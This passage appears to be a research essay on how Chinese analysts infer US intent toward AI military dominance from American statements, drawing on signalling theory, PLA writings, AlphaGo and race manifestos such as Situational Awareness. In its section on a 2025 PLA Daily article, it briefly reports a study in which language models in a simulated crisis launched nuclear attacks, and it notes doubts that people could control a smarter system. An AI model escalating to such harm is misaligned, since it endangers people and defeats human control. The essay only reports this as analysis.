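# Whose statements rivals treat as signals of US intent to gain AI military dominance

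## How a rival judges intent from what Americans say

Between 2024 and 2026, several prominent Americans and US institutions called for the United States to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence. They included the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, a former OpenAI researcher writing as a private essayist, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, and the White House. A reader in Beijing could see their statements as parts of one campaign, even though the speakers have very different powers. The White House can direct federal agencies and ask Congress for money, while the commission can only make recommendations. A chief executive can steer a company, and an essayist can only try to persuade readers.

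Analysts and officials in China, and to some extent in Russia, have to decide what they can infer about US plans from American statements about AI. They may dismiss a company head's warning about China as salesmanship, or take it as an early sign of what the US government will do next. Their judgment depends heavily on who they think is speaking and what motive they see. It also depends on whether the speaker means military dominance (a lead so large that a rival could neither defend itself nor deter an attack) or only a lead in markets and technology.

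Many of the statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, but most of those in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describe a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest technology, so a Chinese text about "AGI" may not be about the same technology as the American text it discusses. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

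Some American writers expect the first country with AGI, or with something well beyond it, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every field indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is unclear whether this is technically possible, but they warn that a government that believed it was might risk a preventive war. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, likewise argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

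Such fears can produce a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the problem in a 1978 article. Snyder recounts in *Robert Jervis* (2000) that Jervis used the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason to defect, to show how states that want only to keep what they have can still end up in an arms race. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence, and it eases when each side can arm in ways that plainly serve only defence.

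That last condition is hard to meet with AI. Hickey points out in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that general models make it easier to turn civilian technology to military use, which leaves other states unsure why anyone is building them. Kot adds in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025) that observers also consider the country. Foreigners find it harder to believe that a product is civilian where private firms answer to the state and where civilian and military industry overlap. Kot's case study covers only American views of China, but a Chinese analyst could reason the same way about a frontier lab that holds a Pentagon contract. Patell and Guest note that rivals may overestimate how close American companies are to the government.

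### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make falsely without penalty, so it proves little by itself, but it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job if she were able and be miserable in it if she were less able, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. In mixed cases, where she would like to exaggerate only somewhat, a vague claim can be credible even when a precise one would not be.

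A company head who wants a defence contract, or export controls that hold back a Chinese competitor, is much like the Sally who wants the better-paid job. Such an executive has reason to call the contest with China urgent whether or not anyone in the US government is planning for military dominance. A sceptical reader in Beijing can therefore set aside much of the rhetoric without assuming the executive is lying.

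A costly signal is an act or statement that a speaker without the stated intention would find expensive to make. Mobilising troops in a crisis is the standard example, since a government that was bluffing would rather not pay for it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 brief and distinguished four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands: a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a pledge to test AI models.
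- Sunk costs: money spent at the start, for instance on large testing facilities.
- Installment costs: payments that continue into the future, such as lasting arrangements to account for the AI chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs: spending up front that the signaller can recover over time, depending on how it behaves, as with investment in models whose workings people can inspect.

Most of these examples are ways to reassure, but the logic applies equally to threatening acts, such as a large military budget for AI or export controls that cost American firms sales. CSET warns that companies lead much of AI innovation and their interests may conflict with those of their home state, so a rival can't assume that a company's costly act reflects the state's intent.

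According to Patell and Guest, costly signals have two weaknesses where AGI is concerned. First, a government that expected AI to give it overwhelming power might accept almost any sacrifice now to look restrained, then change course once it had the power. Second, intentions change as new people take office and people already in office change their minds, so a sincere American promise in 2026 might not bind anyone in 2030.

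Statements between governments are also more informative than they look. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) describes how a threat can damage a whole relationship, well beyond the matter in dispute. A government that cares little about the matter has a reason not to risk that damage, so a threat tells the other side that the government making it probably does care. White House statements therefore carry some weight even before any money follows, because the White House, unlike an essayist, has such a relationship to lose.

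Jervis had drawn a related distinction in 1970, between signals and indices. Signals, in his sense, are what an actor puts out to project an intention, and the actor can fake them. Indices are facts about the actor that are too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder traces what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals to this distinction, though the match is close but not exact, because an actor can reveal an index unintentionally. For example, a president's speech about AI leadership is a signal, while the number of AI systems already in use in American military commands is an index. A foreign intelligence service would learn from that number even if no American official mentioned it.

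### Words with several audiences

American statements about AI rarely have a single audience. A chief executive's essay reaches investors, members of Congress, customers and job applicants, and, once translated, Chinese readers. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models how having two audiences affects a speaker's credibility. The speaker knows which of two facts is true, and the two listeners do not. For each fact, *v* is what the speaker gains when the first listener acts on the truth rather than on a lie, and *w* is what the speaker gains when the second listener does. A negative value means the speaker does better by lying to that listener. In private, the speaker is credible to a listener only if that listener's value is not negative for either fact. In public, only the sum *v* + *w* must not be negative for either fact.

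Suppose a firm would always like to scare a rival away from its market, so the rival ignores anything the firm tells it in private. If the firm also needs honest dealings with lenders, and the lenders matter more to it, the rival can learn from what the firm announces in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this discipline. If scaring the rival matters more, the lenders can't trust the public announcement, even though they could have trusted the firm in private. They call this subversion. Sometimes neither listener could believe the speaker in private but both can believe a public statement, because the speaker's incentives to lie to each of them are opposed.

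What an analyst in Beijing believes usually matters much less to an American AI company than what investors or Congress believe, so how much the analyst can learn from the company's statements depends on what keeps it honest at home. Customers can soon test a claim about what a model does, but hardly anyone can penalise a chief executive for being wrong about what the Pentagon will want in five years. A foreign reader therefore has to judge each claim in a chief executive's essay separately, because the essay may be fairly good evidence about the company's product but poor evidence about the government.

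### What leaders and intelligence services have gone by

These theories describe how a careful observer should read words. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments have done it in practice, reviewing more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She examined British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She wanted to know whether observers judged an adversary's intentions by its costly actions, its military capabilities, or whatever information fitted their expectations and struck them as vivid.

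Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, trusted Hitler's private assurances until March 1939, when the invasion of Czechoslovakia broke promises Hitler had made to him in person. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his view of Soviet aims. Actions that required sacrifice persuaded some leaders but not others, as people tended to interpret evidence to fit what they already believed. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, did not take even the invasion of Afghanistan as proof that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion, and Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, discounted Gorbachev's large concessions.

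Intelligence services judged intent by counting weapons. The British Chiefs of Staff inferred Germany's intentions from its rate of rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin expected war in the autumn of 1939 because he thought German forces would be at their peak then. American estimates of the Soviet Union were partly circular: analysts assumed certain Soviet intentions in order to project future forces, then used those projections to infer intentions. Leaders made little use of this work. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled that he had to allow for the fact that Carter had met the Soviet leader and he had not.

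If Chinese institutions work in a similar way, a vivid essay by a private American might influence top leaders. It would otherwise seem to matter little to them, because it involves no meeting with the president and doesn't add to a count of missiles or data centres. By vivid, Yarhi-Milo means concrete, easy to imagine and emotionally involving. An essay that narrates how the United States wins a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is all three. A line in a defence budget is a better guide to policy but much less vivid.

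Yarhi-Milo's findings may well not apply to China, because all three of her cases have Western democracies judging non-democratic adversaries. She chose them mainly because non-democracies do not release enough material to show how their officials reasoned, and China poses the same problem. She also did not try to establish whether the leaders and analysts she studied had judged their adversaries correctly.

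### Evidence of intent, of policy and of capability

A Chinese reader can treat an American statement as evidence of any of three things:

- present state intent, meaning what the US government itself is trying to achieve now;
- future policy, meaning what it may do later, perhaps because the speaker has influence or because the argument catches on;
- capability, meaning what American AI systems can do or soon will.

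The value of a statement as evidence depends on whether a rival is judging current US intent, future policy or capability. A private essay is poor evidence of what the government wants today, but it may be decent evidence of future policy if officials are reading it or if people who share its views are likely to take office. A frontier lab's account of its newest model is mainly evidence of capability. Readers do confuse these kinds of evidence. Patell and Guest cite research on the Go-playing program AlphaGo in which Chinese military researchers treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of the state's.

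Some statements can be much stronger evidence of present intent than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. A Chinese analyst initially thinks it 30% likely that Washington seeks military dominance through AI, then reads either a private essay calling for dominance or a funded government directive to pursue it.

| Invented example | Chance of seeing it if Washington seeks dominance | Chance of seeing it if Washington does not | Analyst's belief afterwards (from 30%) |
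|---|---|---|---|
| Private essay | 90% | 80% | about 33% |
| Funded directive | 70% | 20% | 60% |

The percentages in the last column come from counting across 1,000 possible worlds. Washington seeks dominance in 300 of them. The essay appears in 270 of those 300 (90%) and in 560 of the other 700 (80%), so Washington seeks dominance in 270 of the 830 worlds with an essay, or about 33%. The directive appears in 210 of the 300 and 140 of the 700, so Washington seeks dominance in 210 of the 350 worlds with a directive, or 60%. The essay raises the analyst's estimate only from 30% to about 33%, because somebody in a country with a free press would probably have written it anyway.

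How much an essay shifts the analyst's belief depends on what the analyst assumes about America. An analyst used to a system in which political writing needs official tolerance might give such an essay only a 30% chance of appearing without the government's approval. It would then raise the analyst's belief to about 56%, nearly as far as the directive did. Repetition can also mislead. Ten independent essays, each as weak as the one in the table, would together raise the belief to about 58%. But essayists read one another, so the tenth should count for much less than the first.

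This kind of calculation also does not allow for decision-makers whose beliefs do not change at all in response to costly signals, and Yarhi-Milo found some.

### Who does the reading in China

Many institutions in China follow American statements about AI. Spokespeople for the foreign and defence ministries respond to some of them. Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, write about them in military newspapers and journals. State-backed think tanks and university scholars publish commentary, and technology media translate and discuss the statements likely to attract readers.

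Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, held that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's rank in the hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) is a guide to Chinese media based on her work and that of the scholar Michael Swaine. The table below follows the guide for the leadership, the party press and signed articles. The entries for the PLA's newspaper and technology media, the kinds of outlets that discuss AI, are based on Miller's rule instead.

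| Voice | Official weight |
|---|---|
| Speeches by top leaders, statements by ministry spokespeople | Highest |
| Editorials in *People's Daily* | High: the paper stands for the Communist Party's Central Committee |
| *PLA Daily* | High for an editorial in the paper's own name, lower for an officer's signed article |
| *People's Daily* articles under the pen name Zhong Sheng | Disputed: Swaine first called them quasi-authoritative, later "at best" a more prominent kind of non-authoritative comment |
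| Signed articles by PLA researchers, think-tank staff and academics | Low as a statement of policy, though useful as expert opinion |
| *Global Times* | Low: a commercial paper that does not speak for its parent, *People's Daily* |
| Technology media | Very low |

The two newspapers that foreigners are most likely to confuse are *PLA Daily* and *Global Times*, since both can sound aggressive. State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026) classes *PLA Daily* as a military organ that does no business. *Global Times* has to sell copies. In December 2016, after Donald Trump spoke by telephone with Taiwan's president, *The Guardian* relied on a *Global Times* editorial for a headline saying that "state media" wanted China to plan to take Taiwan by force. Even so, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such pieces show what domestic pressure the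 government is under, and is allowing, and where the limits of acceptable debate lie.

Expert writing also needs to be read with care, because experts, too, risk little by making claims. Miller, in *Valedictory*, describes Chinese think-tank specialists who advance their careers by pitching ideas to the leadership, much as their counterparts do in Washington. A PLA researcher who warns that an American essay reveals a plan for domination may believe it, but may also want a bigger budget for military AI. Miller suggests that such articles may have no political importance until a leader takes them up.

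### What published commentary cannot show

Published commentary is evidence of what people in China say in public, but it is weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Miller describes two parallel systems of political writing. The internal system (*neibu*) restricts who may read a text but leaves the content fairly open, so that officials can weigh competing views before a decision. Anyone can read the public system's texts, but censors control their content because their purpose is to explain the party's line once leaders have settled it. If someone in Beijing has written a frank assessment of whether an American chief executive speaks for the Pentagon, it is most likely in the internal system.

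Public sources also serve their publishers' aims. According to the Chinese defence ministry's website, quoted in Exovera's *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (2025), one purpose of the site is to "display the good image of the Chinese military". A spokesperson who accuses the United States of seeking hegemony in AI may be reporting an assessment or only trying to make China look peaceful by comparison.

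Silence in the Chinese press is just as hard to interpret. If Chinese newspapers ignore an American statement about AI, their editors may have found it unimportant, or they may have been ordered to ignore it. A week before Trump's inauguration in January 2017, censors told Chinese outlets to use only copy from the state news agency Xinhua on relations with the United States and forbade unauthorised criticism of Trump's words, according to a leaked instruction that *China Digital Times* published. Such leaks are difficult to authenticate.

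Commentators are probably further from decisions than they used to be. USCC's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) found that Xi's personal power over decisions had increased dramatically, and outsiders know little about what information reaches him. When two of the most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, lost their posts in January 2026, Beijing released so little credible information that, as China Leadership Monitor reported, competing theories about the cause multiplied. If foreigners cannot establish why Xi removed his top generals, they are unlikely to learn how he interpreted an American's blog post.

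Miller still thinks the public record is worth the effort of studying it. A Chinese newspaper article may be untrue, but its source is certain, and a change in wording can reveal a decision. For years Chinese media listed the "four modernizations" with agriculture first and industry second. In February 1981 they all switched the order, without any authoritative explanation, and kept the new order from then on. A new official phrase about American AI that was repeated across the party press would deserve the same attention, and far more than a single angry column would.

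The Chinese government's later actions are a further check, since budgets and export restrictions are harder to fake than editorials. But it is hard to tie an action to a particular American statement. If China began a programme to build domestic AI chips a month after a famous American essay about AGI, it might be responding to the essay. It might equally be responding to the American export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from advanced chips and would have been reason enough on their own.

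## Chinese military writing on the Third Offset Strategy, AlphaGo and AGI

On 15 November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Defense Innovation Initiative, a programme to keep the American military ahead of its rivals through new technology. He said he expected it to grow into a third "offset" strategy, and it became known as the Third Offset Strategy. To offset an opponent's strengths is to counter them with something different instead of matching them. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021) traces the idea to the 1950s, when the United States relied on nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet bloc's larger armies, and to the 1970s and 1980s, when it turned to precision-guided weapons and stealth. By 2014 China and Russia had accurate long-range weapons of their own, and Pentagon planners feared that American forces would struggle to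 reach a war in Asia or Europe.

The speech was plainly an official statement. Hagel headed the Defense Department, sent its staff a memo about the initiative the same day and put his deputy, Robert Work, in charge of it. He also said that it "will shape our programs, plans, and budgets", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. His stated aim in the speech, quoted in Keck's *A Tale of Two Offset Strategies* (2014), was to "sustain and advance America's military dominance". The memo used the milder word "superiority". Hagel also warned that the United States could no longer take its dominance for granted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017).

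Work described a more modest goal than dominance. In a public interview a year later, published by the U.S. Department of Defense as *Reagan Defense Forum*, he said the whole purpose of the strategy was to convince Russia and China never to fight the United States with conventional weapons. He counted both as great powers, which by his definition had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so he was not describing a lead that would leave either country unable to deter an attack. He also expected any technical advantage to be temporary. His "big idea" was to combine people with AI. Learning machines would respond to cyberattacks and fast missiles, software would help commanders decide, and robots and autonomous weapons would fight alongside soldiers.

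Other parts of the interview could easily have alarmed a Chinese reader. Work said an authoritarian adversary forced to copy American methods would have to change its military and ultimately its society. He and his aides also expected rivals to be watching. Gentile and colleagues describe a plan to reveal some capabilities to deter rivals and conceal others for use in war.

But the US government was divided. According to Gentile and colleagues, Work and other officials complained that the Obama White House, which wanted friendlier relations with Beijing, refused to the end to let China be described as a potential adversary. A Chinese analyst who took Hagel's speech as the settled intent of the whole government would therefore have read too much into it. The speech was a better guide to later policy, because the next administration's 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of the same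 ideas.

### A trap, a hoax or a real bid for superiority

Chinese analysts agreed that the Third Offset Strategy came from the US government but disagreed about its motive. Fan Gaoyue, a retired PLA senior colonel, wrote that Chinese newspapers and journals had carried hundreds of papers on the subject. In *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, Fan (2017) sorted their views into three camps. Some thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race on American terms. Others called it a hoax to cover American weaknesses. The rest saw a real attempt to strengthen US technological superiority and protect allies. So a defence secretary's official announcement, even with a budget behind it, did not convince all analysts that the US meant what it said.

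The trap theory drew on Soviet history. Fan wrote that the previous offset had played a role in the collapse of the Soviet economy, and that China would not "follow the track of the overturned cart". But Fan thought Washington did want lasting military superiority, because it was anxious about its relative decline, and might not be able to afford it. Automatic spending cuts threatened to take nearly $1 trillion from the defence budget over ten years. Fan also noted that the strategy might help the US military win more research money, which would give the Pentagon a motive to promote it.

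*Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (Wood, 2016) collected some of the earlier reactions. Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who taught at air force colleges, saw the strategy as an extension of existing US policy towards China. They thought it would need wide support in Washington because of its cost, and that any lead would be hard to keep because technology spreads. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy, called the strategy "Cold War thinking" in the journal of an institute under China's Ministry of State Security. Three researchers at a state aerospace company thought the strategy centred on precision weapons and the electronic warfare that these depend on, and that the Americans wanted more intelligent systems partly to cope with jamming.

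Fan predicted that China would not respond tit for tat but would invest in the technologies it needed most, probably aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare. Fan did not name AI. Fan was writing in English for a University of California project with some US Army funding, and a retired officer addressing Americans has reason to sound calm. Six months later, China issued a national plan for AI.

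### What the Lancaster study counted

The most systematic evidence on Chinese military writing about AI comes from Jinghan Zeng's Lancaster University study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025). Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. Zeng reviewed every article and used text-analysis software to count words and identify those that came before and after "USA".

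Ninety of the 140 articles, which Zeng gives as 64.2%, mention the United States at least once. That figure does not measure how many are mainly about America, or how many describe it as a threat. Word counts are a better measure of emphasis. "USA" was among the 20 most frequent words, excluding "AI", "intelligent" and "military", and it appeared more often than the names of all other countries combined, with Russia second. Common phrases included "American national defense", "the US publishes" and "the US proposes", so the writers were evidently following US documents as well as technology.

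In the earliest article, a 1988 piece on software to support management decisions, Qian Xiaojiang pointed to rapid American progress and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few articles followed until 2015, when the number began to climb. Nearly all the authors wanted China to act quickly. An exception came in 2022, when Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reform based on a vague idea of what AI can do might bring confusion and disorder to the PLA.

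The writers treated America as both a threat and a model. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Americans had released the Third Offset Strategy to widen their lead over potential opponents, and that "being backward means being under the control of others". Wang concluded that China urgently needed to develop military AI, work that Wang's employer would have wanted the state to fund. Many of the 140 articles came from military institutes and companies that stood to gain from alarm, but Zeng does not examine such motives.

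The sample includes an article on the Third Offset Strategy only if its title contains both search words. That would exclude Ye Jianjun's article and a 2014 piece by Hu Xin entitled "Hope or Fantasy", so sceptics may be under-represented. The sample is also small. Chinese strategists and defence academics have published thousands of commentaries, reports and articles on military AI, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*.

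Zeng found that the authors wanted to catch up with the United States more than to overtake it. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, reached a different conclusion from the words of senior officers. In *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (2018), she quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, calling on the PLA to "turn sharply to surpass". Both findings can hold, because a researcher asking for funds has reason to stress how far behind China is, while a general may prefer to set an ambitious goal. Liu's words deserve more weight as evidence of what the PLA intends.

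### AlphaGo as evidence of capability

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. DeepMind was an American-owned company in London and AlphaGo was a civilian project, but Chinese military writers treated the result as a measure of American strength. Although the PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, found that its thinking about AI had been influenced "not by a war but by a game".

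The PLA reacted to the AlphaGo match within weeks. Kania cites a summary, dated 2 April 2016, of a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Participants came from the PLA's National Defense University, its National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Science, which advises the top command directly. Go interested them because it demands complex analysis and planning, as command does. Some PLA thinkers later predicted a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting moves too fast for human minds and keeping people in control becomes a liability.

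The most cited and downloaded of the 140 articles in the Lancaster sample was a 2016 paper on AlphaGo's technical principles and military potential. One of its authors was Hu Xiaofeng, a major general and professor at the National Defense University who had designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargame. In another article that year, Hu argued that an army can catch up gradually in machinery and information technology, but that with "intelligentisation", the PLA's word for the shift to warfare driven by AI, "war may not give you time to catch up". He drew the same lesson from AlphaGo, which a private company had built, and from Deep Green, a Pentagon research project on AI support for commanders.

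AlphaGo's victory was much closer to what Jervis called an index than to a signal. Anyone could check the result, so nobody had to ask whether DeepMind was sincere or wanted a contract. It was less clear whether the program's skill would carry over to war, since in Go both players see the whole board and the rules never change. The military lesson was therefore largely the readers' own inference.

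OpenAI's ChatGPT, a later private product, led to a different response. In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng argues that the chatbot's success made the Chinese anxious about losing ground and about ideological control at home. The government then introduced generative AI regulations to preserve domestic stability.

### The White House reports of 2016

In October 2016 the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a companion plan for AI research and development. The plan was one of three AI reports from the Obama administration, according to CNAS's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Zeng found that many Chinese strategists took the two October documents as a sign that Washington meant to make AI a national strategy.

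Some Chinese writers were careless about who had issued US strategies and plans. In a 2020 article, Ji and Zhang wrongly wrote that the US military proposed the Third Offset Strategy in 2016 and also released the research and development plan. Hagel had announced the strategy in 2014, and the White House released the plan. A reader who relied on Ji and Zhang would mistake a civilian research plan for a military one and think the American programme was more unified than it was. Zeng quotes their sentence as typical of the sample but does not mention the errors.

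In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which sets goals up to 2030. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) is a full English translation. The plan calls for AI to support military command, simulation and equipment, and makes cooperation between civilian and military developers one of six main tasks. It also aims for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion. Some foreign analysts saw so many similarities to the American documents that they said China was carrying out America's own strategy.

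### Cause, or only order in time

In Zeng's account of these events, American announcements and successes made China insecure and compelled it to react. Some Chinese events that fell in between complicate this account.

| Date | On the American side | On the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | | Xi Jinping calls for military innovation to keep pace with world trends |
| November 2014 | Hagel announces the Third Offset Strategy | |
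| January 2016 | | *PLA Daily* carries an article on the dawn of an "intelligentisation" revolution in warfare |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| April 2016 | | A PLA journal summarises a workshop on the match |
| May 2016 | | Four government departments issue a three-year AI plan |
| October 2016 | The White House releases its AI reports | |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, China's leading player | |
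| July 2017 | | The State Council issues the national AI plan |

Xi was urging the armed forces to innovate before Hagel spoke, and a PLA author was writing about an AI revolution in warfare before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. China also had a government plan for AI before the White House reports came out. Kania points out that companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had made rapid advances before the national plan. Better AI could by itself have produced more military articles and more government plans in both countries. Zeng does not compare the growth in military articles with that in Chinese writing on AI generally, so it is unclear whether the rise after 2015 came from American influence or a worldwide boom in AI.

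There is still good evidence of some influence. The PLA workshop was explicitly about AlphaGo, and Chinese authors cited the Third Offset Strategy as a reason to hurry. The similarities between the Chinese and American national plans would be hard to explain if Chinese officials had not studied the American ones. Kania judges that the Lee Sedol match appears to have partly prompted China's 2017 plan, against the background of the American reports. Ke Jie's defeat is a less likely cause, because it came only two months before the plan.

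American events therefore probably affected the timing and form of China's national plan more than the decision to pursue military AI. It is unclear which event mattered most, because AlphaGo, the Third Offset Strategy and the White House reports all came within two years, and the officials who drafted the plan have not published their reasons. Copying a rival's plan is also weak evidence of fear, since a government may simply think the plan is good.

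### The *PLA Daily* article on AGI

Hu Xiaofeng returned to the subject on 21 January 2025, when *PLA Daily* published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", which he wrote with his university colleague Rong Ming. It filled a page of the newspaper's military forum, in a long-running series on intelligentised warfare. A signed article carries little weight as a statement of policy, but Hu's standing makes this one valuable as expert opinion. Hu and Rong use the full term 通用人工智能 once and then the English letters "AGI", and the editor's note describes intelligence on a par with that of humans, so the article is evidently not about general-purpose AI in the everyday sense.

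Rong and Hu reject the view that AI only improves existing weapons. They expect AGI to speed up science itself and to give autonomous weapons the speed and numbers to make attack strong and defence difficult. They also consider whether AGI might prevent wars. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, and AGI could reduce such misjudgements if it makes fewer errors than people do. But it could also make its users overconfident. If attack has the advantage, a condition Jervis identified in 1978, the best defence is to strike first. Rong and Hu warn that this would create new security dilemmas and raise the risk of war.

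They also think a military could easily overestimate what its adversary's AGI can do, because nobody has practical experience of AGI in war. They doubt that people could control a system more intelligent than themselves. Even so, they conclude that the PLA should embrace AGI as well as treat it with caution. Its first tasks, they write, include learning to work with AGI and guarding against an adversary's surprise attack with it.

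Rong and Hu's sources are mostly Western, but none is a statement of US policy. In addition to Blainey, they cite the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton on control, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari on machines that tell stories, and Plato's cave. They also describe an experiment in which language models in a simulated crisis launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position. They credit the experiment to Cornell University, which only hosted the website where the paper appeared. The researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution.

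Rong and Hu do not name the adversary or mention the United States anywhere in their article. They also do not mention the USCC's recommendation, made two months earlier, that Congress fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They may have had it in mind, but nothing in the text supports calling the article a reply. The article shows that PLA scholars were worried about what AGI could do in an enemy's hands, regardless of what any American had said about wanting it.

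The article's English translator found no visible follow-up to it. In 2025 and 2026, PLA writers turned to more practical matters, such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and linking AI to command systems. The PLA had been trying to buy AI well before Rong and Hu wrote. CSET's report *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024.

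## Race manifestos: Situational Awareness, Superintelligence Strategy and AI 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It described what AGI might do in American hands, seven months before Rong and Hu considered what it might do in an enemy's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) followed with *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario told mostly month by month, came out in April. All three are race manifestos, long texts by private citizens on how states will or should compete for AGI or superintelligence. Their authors disagreed about whether the United States should try for dominance.

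### A decisive lead and a government project

Aschenbrenner means military dominance in the strict sense. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI progress became very fast.

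He expects that advantage to hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would then build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that such a plan would work completely. A state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable the whole arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. But a Chinese nuclear planner could want to guard against Aschenbrenner's scenario even without thinking it likely.

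In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs "voluntarily" merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He doesn't think this requires formal nationalisation, because the labs might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

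In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". That fits his prediction of a government project, but he also writes that "the United States must win" and considers the project the only sane option. He thinks an early treaty with China is fanciful. Instead, he proposes that Washington offer a deal once it is clear that America will win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Beijing would have little reason to trust these promises, since America could drop them after winning.

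The essay is evidence against the idea that Washington was already seeking dominance through AGI in 2024. Aschenbrenner praises the export controls on chips but complains that the government is otherwise inattentive, and he predicts the project rather than describing it as under way. Ivanka Trump, the next president's daughter, reshared the essay, according to Inside the Machine's *Panda vs. Eagle*. That suggests it had reached well beyond AI researchers, but it is weak evidence about what a Trump administration would do. The USCC's recommendation of a Manhattan Project-like programme, five months after the essay, was a better reason for a foreign analyst to take the prediction seriously.

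### Sabotage as the answer to a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* came from writers with closer ties to the US government than Aschenbrenner had. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired a congressional commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company that worked for the Pentagon. Their co-author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A Chinese reader who knew only these biographies might expect the paper to propose a plan for American supremacy.

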